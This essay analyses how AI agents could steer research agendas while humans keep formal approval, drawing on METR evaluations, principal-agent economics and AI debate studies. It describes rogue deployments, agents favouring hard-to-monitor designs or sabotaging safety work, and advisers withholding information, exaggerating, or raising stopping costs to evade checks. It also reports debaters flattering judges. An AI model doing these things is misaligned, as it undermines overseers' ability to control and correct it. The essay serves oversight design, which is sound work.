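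The best outside evidence on the agents' abilities comes from METR, an independent evaluator that examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker when the work needed strategic judgment. This finding is about ability, and a company could still let agents make strategic decisions they are bad at. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that people still set the higher-level directions at the leading companies, but expect this to change soon.

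### What companies and assessors track

Most of the official measures concern how fast research moves. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said in a securities filing of 2 November that it might soon meet this threshold. A company could cross such a threshold while people still chose every research problem. It could also hand its whole research agenda to AI agents without crossing the threshold, if the agents chose badly and progress slowed.

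The disputes about these measures also concern speed. Anthropic's employees had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much help as it was seeing. Redwood Research replied, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that speeding up people's work fivefold would probably be enough. Even if both sides were wrong by several times, it would not affect who decides what the research is about.

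Outside assessors have had a similar focus. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI and thought AI was mainly helping researchers, not working autonomously. METR had also planned to verify how much computing Anthropic devoted to safety, which would have been a direct check on part of the research agenda. But Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through the assessment and that Anthropic redacted most of the decisive evidence.

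METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* dealt with control more directly, asking whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make it withstand a company's serious efforts to stop it. Participating companies could withdraw from the exercise without any announcement, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend.

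An agent can steer research without going rogue, by recommending topics through the normal process and getting permission for each one. Pistillo and colleagues describe agents that favour designs people will find hard to monitor, approve safety experiments likely to waste time, or spend computing power on improving their own hacking skills.

Monitoring for harmful behaviour would probably miss a preference that shows only across hundreds of reasonable choices. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. That means people read at most about one in a million of all records. Even someone who judged every record perfectly could miss the preference, because each choice would look reasonable on its own.

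OpenAI came closer to measuring who sets research direction. It sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI whose first category is deciding what to work on. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. An agent might write 100,000 words of code and one sentence recommending a topic, and that sentence could determine what a team works on for the next year.

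Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring authority instead. Companies would report how much computing agents can spend on experiments without asking anyone, and would list the major decisions they reserve for people. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. The proposal puts choosing a question and choosing an experiment in the same category. It would need to separate them, because otherwise the nine agents that designed every experiment on a problem people had set would look much like agents that had set the problem themselves.

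The limit on unapproved computing is the easiest of these measures to check, because a company can compare it with its own records. This would show when an agent had its own computing budget, but not how much influence an agent without one had by writing the proposals that people approved, especially if it knew more about the subject than they did.

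## Approving proposals from an adviser who knows more

An AI that writes research proposals can largely control the research agenda even if a person must approve each one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect that as people hand more research over to AI, their role will become like a funding body's. Economists have long studied similar relationships between people, such as a board approving a manager's plans or a supervisor approving a student's topic, where the approver knows less than the proposer.

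Their models can apply to an AI whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. The AI only has to recommend some projects more often than a fully informed overseer would, which could be a by-product of its training.

### The right to decide and real control

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to make a decision from actual control over it. In their model, an overseer and an adviser each try to find out what a set of projects is worth. An informed overseer picks the project she likes best. An uninformed overseer approves whatever an informed adviser recommends, because a project picked blindly could do serious harm, while the adviser's favourite is better for her than no project. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

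Let E be the chance that the overseer is informed, e the chance that the adviser is, and α the share of the best payoff that the overseer gets from the adviser's favourite project. Before subtracting the cost of checking, the overseer can expect

E + (1 − E) × e × α

of the best payoff. Suppose the director of the health institute is informed 30 percent of the time and its AI 90 percent of the time, and the AI's favourite project gives the institute 60 percent of the best payoff. The AI then decides 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent of cases, although the director has the right to decide all of them. The institute can expect 0.3 + 0.63 × 0.6 = 0.678, or about 68 percent of the best payoff. Without the AI it would get 30 percent, so the director is right to rely on it.

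Counting an overseer's vetoes would not show how much she controls, because an approval may mean that she agreed or that she didn't know enough to object. The adviser may also stop proposing projects it predicts she will refuse.

Checking a human adviser's proposals more closely can backfire. He works to find a good project partly because he hopes to get his own favourite approved, and he has less reason to do so if the overseer will probably overrule him. Suppose his chance of being informed falls in proportion to the share of cases the director leaves to him. If the director raises her own chance from 30 to 40 percent, his drops from 90 to 77 percent. The institute still gets about 68 percent of the best payoff, and the director has spent more time checking. It would have got 72 percent if he had kept working as hard. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with checking for embezzlement or tax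 evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour.

This loss of effort mostly doesn't apply to an AI, because the institute can decide how much computing the AI uses to look for projects. The director can therefore check an AI more closely than she would a human adviser. An exception is an AI whose developers reward it only when someone approves its proposals. It might learn to put less work into topics on which the overseer usually decides for herself.

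The director's effort is a bigger worry. In the model, being informed is worth 1 − eα of her best payoff. If the AI goes from being informed 50 percent of the time to 90 percent, that value falls from 70 to 46 percent. She therefore has less reason to check a more capable AI, even if its preferences are no closer to the institute's. Aghion and Tirole also find that overseers investigate less when they have many subordinates or urgent decisions. Agents that produce hundreds of proposals a day could create both conditions.

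She also can't count on the adviser to inform her. Suppose the adviser gets 60 percent of the most it could get when she knows enough to pick her own favourite project. When she is uninformed, it gets 90 percent on average, because its own favourite is usually chosen. This adviser does better if she stays uninformed, so it would avoid giving her information that made checking easier.

The model also assumes that the adviser's favourite is never harmful, which nobody can take for granted with an AI. If one favourite in 20 did harm more than about 11 times as large as the best payoff, the director would do better to refuse everything she could not check. Past approvals are a poor guide to this risk because, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, training an AI on human approval concentrates its remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

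### The power of whoever writes the proposal

An overseer who fully understands a proposal can still lose out if someone else chooses what she votes on. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public spending, such as school budgets, where officials propose a sum and voters can only accept or reject it.

Suppose a scale measures how speculative the institute's research is. The director's ideal is 0 and the AI's is 10. The present programme is at −4, which the director finds too cautious. She prefers whichever option is closer to 0. If the AI can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer 4. This is as far from her ideal as the present programme, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that ties pass. The programme moves 8 points toward the AI's ideal, and the director is no better off.

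The proposer's power depends on what happens after a refusal. If the present programme were at −1, the AI could get at most 1. If it were at −10, the AI could get its ideal of 10. This is why Romer and Rosenthal doubted zero-base budgeting, a popular reform that makes agencies justify their whole budget from scratch. Lawmakers may approve almost any proposal if they dread that refusing it would leave the agency with a budget of zero.

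A director is in the same position if her computers will stand idle unless she approves the AI's plan. She can protect herself by keeping a decent alternative ready, such as a modest programme her own staff wrote. But she still has to know how good the alternative is. If the AI convinced her that a programme at −4 was really at −7, she would accept a proposal at 7.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. An AI that has read years of the institute's decisions might come close to knowing this, and it could learn more from each refusal. But their model covers a single vote, whereas a director can refuse a proposal and ask for a better one if she can wait.

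### Why an overseer should forbid some good projects

Often the overseer can examine the project the adviser picked but can't see what else was available. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, ask which projects she should permit in that case. Their work began with mergers, where a competition authority sees the merger a firm proposes but not the alternatives. They conclude that the overseer should forbid some projects she would be glad to have, in the hope that the adviser will propose a better one.

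The following example adapts one from a 2008 draft by Armstrong and Vickers. Suppose each project the AI finds is equally likely to be a solid project or a pet project. A solid project is worth 100 to the institute and 50 to the AI, while a pet project is worth 10 to the institute and 90 to the AI. The AI always proposes the permitted project that is worth most to it.

| Projects the AI finds | Institute's average payoff if it permits both kinds | If it permits only solid projects |
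|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 96.9 |

With one project, the ban only makes the institute miss an occasional project worth 10. With five, the AI almost always has a pet project to propose, so a director who approves everything of positive value gains little. An AI can look through far more options than a person can, which is a reason to give it less freedom.

The ban works only if the director keeps to it. Sometimes the AI will find only pet projects, and she will be tempted to approve one because it is worth 10 to the institute and refusing it yields nothing. If she gives in, the AI has a reason to hide its solid projects next time. She might do slightly better by approving a random half of the pet projects it proposes, provided that the AI can't submit another project after a refusal. Proposing a pet project would then be worth only 45 to the AI on average,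 so it would propose a solid one whenever it could. With two projects to choose from, the institute's average would rise from 75 to about 76.

Armstrong and Vickers show that when the adviser has to work to find projects, the overseer may even want to permit some that harm her so that the adviser keeps searching. The institute can avoid this concession by paying for more computing.

The assumption that the overseer can measure what the chosen project is worth to both sides fits an AI badly. The director may not know what a project is worth to the institute, let alone what the AI gains from it. But she can still use a rule from the model and hold a project to a higher standard the more the adviser stands to gain from it. A proposal that would give the AI more computing power, or teach it how people monitor AI, should need a stronger case than an equally promising study of flu.

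### Rejected options and rival proposers

A director could ask the AI to list the projects it rejected. If she knew it had found exactly two, she could demand to see both and choose for herself. Armstrong and Vickers point out that this fails when she doesn't know how many projects exist, or when the adviser can invent extra ones. An AI could write twenty weak alternatives in a minute to make its favourite look good. Logs of its search would help her check the list, but they would leave out any option the AI had passed over without writing anything down. Even with a complete list, she would still have to judge which project was best.

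Independent rivals would weaken the AI's control over the agenda. Suppose a second AI has an ideal of −10 on the scale of speculative research. If the first proposes 4, the second can win with −3.9, then the first can win with 3.8, and so on until both are close to the director's ideal of 0. But if both AIs have an ideal of 10, neither has a reason to propose anything below 4. The institute could give them one by rewarding whichever AI wins, but they might then compete to write the most persuasive proposal. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition would remove all of the proposer's power.

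Copies of one model are therefore poor rivals, even apart from the errors they share. The director needs evidence that her proposers really differ, and she must be able to tell which proposal better serves the institute. Comparing two proposals may be easier than judging the value of one on its own, but the AI safety researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed even about comparisons.

### Limits, recorded forecasts and stopping rules

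Limits on topics and budgets let the director make some decisions before she sees any proposal. If she caps the scale of speculative research at 1, the AI can't propose 4, however persuasively it writes. To set the cap, she has to know roughly what scale she would ideally want, since a cap in the wrong place would exclude the best projects. She must also be able to tell whether a proposal is actually within the limits. An AI confined to malaria could describe a general study of genetics as malaria research, and one with a spending limit could split a large project into ten small ones.

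A budget limit can also help her decide where to spend her time. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that an overseer should delegate the decisions that matter least to her. Suppose the director can study 30 of 100 proposals, and the 30 largest account for 80 percent of the value at stake. If she studies those and leaves the others to the AI, the institute can expect 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 91 percent of the best payoff, compared with 68 percent if she picks 30 at random. But she has to know which proposals are important, and cost is an imperfect guide because a cheap pilot study may determine what the institute spends millions on next year.

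Recorded forecasts can expose exaggeration. When the AI recommends a project, it must state how likely the project is to succeed and what would count as success. The director can't verify the forecast at the time, but she can later compare it with the result. Suppose the AI gives each of 20 projects a 60 percent chance and only six succeed. If the forecasts were right and the projects independent, six or fewer successes would happen less than 1 percent of the time. Twenty projects can be enough to detect exaggeration, far fewer than it takes to tell which of two choosers picks better projects, because she is testing the AI against its own forecasts.

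But accurate forecasts don't prove that the AI chose well. It could correctly give every pet project a 60 percent chance and never mention the solid ones. It could also look accurate by choosing projects with predictable results, as the study of small AI experiments showed. The director has to make sure the stated test of success measures something the institute cares about. To check forecasts for projects the AI advised against, she would have to fund some of them, perhaps chosen at random.

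Stopping rules let the director correct a mistake after work has begun. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which the adviser can start without permission and the overseer can step in later at a cost. She intervenes only when the gain from switching projects exceeds that cost. If a project is worth 60 and she discovers one worth 100, she will switch if stopping costs 20 but not if it costs 50. An AI could therefore protect a weak project by buying equipment early or making other work depend on the project, since either can raise the cost of stopping.

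Romer and Rosenthal's model also suggests that the AI can get more out of the director when it asks for the rest of the money halfway through a project than it could at the beginning. By then, her alternative to continuing may be a useless half-finished study, which is worse than the programme she started with. She can reduce this pressure by dividing projects into stages that each produce something useful, and by deciding in advance what result would end the work. To choose that result, she needs to know what failure looks like early on. Otherwise a strict rule could make her give up too soon, as one agent did in the six-day research projects.

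### Debate between AIs

Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the AIs. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decide between them. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser than with a debate, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

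*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with two possible answers to each question. Roughly half began with a false general belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that chance could easily explain.

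The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is disappointing given that guessing would give 50 percent. The published percentages imply that the main debate group had only 92 people, so the margin of error is about 10 points. Chance could also explain the final gap between debate and a single adviser. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, worked better and raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. Group discussion after the debate added nothing. When weaker AIs judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop was not statistically significant.

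Stronger debaters may make the judge's job harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared four forms of oversight. Debate worked best at a fixed skill gap, but all four did worse as the AI being overseen became stronger.

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with a known answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models on mathematics and told the judge to consider only whether the original answer was correct. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims that were either true or false. Nobody can give a judge an equally clear instruction for deciding which disease to study.

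Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closer to the choice of a research problem in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. Before a debate, they described to the model a judge whose views conflicted with its own and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would presumably favour. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. The models were more persuasive when defending what they had said they believed, but another AI rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant.

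The judge in these debates was also an AI, and it chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. One side may have had the better case, but Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's existing beliefs strongly influenced its choices. They could not measure the judge's accuracy because the questions had no right answers. A director who held a debate about gut bacteria and malaria would face the same difficulty, and two AIs that knew her views might both flatter them. She could at least hide her preference from both AIs and have them write their arguments at the same time.

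True statements can mislead her too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debate can lead the judge to the correct verdict while the selection and framing of the evidence influence her later judgments. For example, the malaria advocate might rightly win an argument about whether the institute has enough patient records while mentioning only the patients a new drug would save. The director would then be right about the records but have a distorted idea of the project's worth.

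Debate could still help by breaking the choice into smaller questions. The director might ask whether the genome database is accurate enough, whether another laboratory has already done the work, and how many patients a result could help. People can check the first two, and a debate might expose a bad estimate of the third. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still require judgments that experts disagree on. If malaria research would save some lives next year and gut bacteria research might save more in twenty years, the director still has to know how much the institute is willing to give up now for a larger benefit later.
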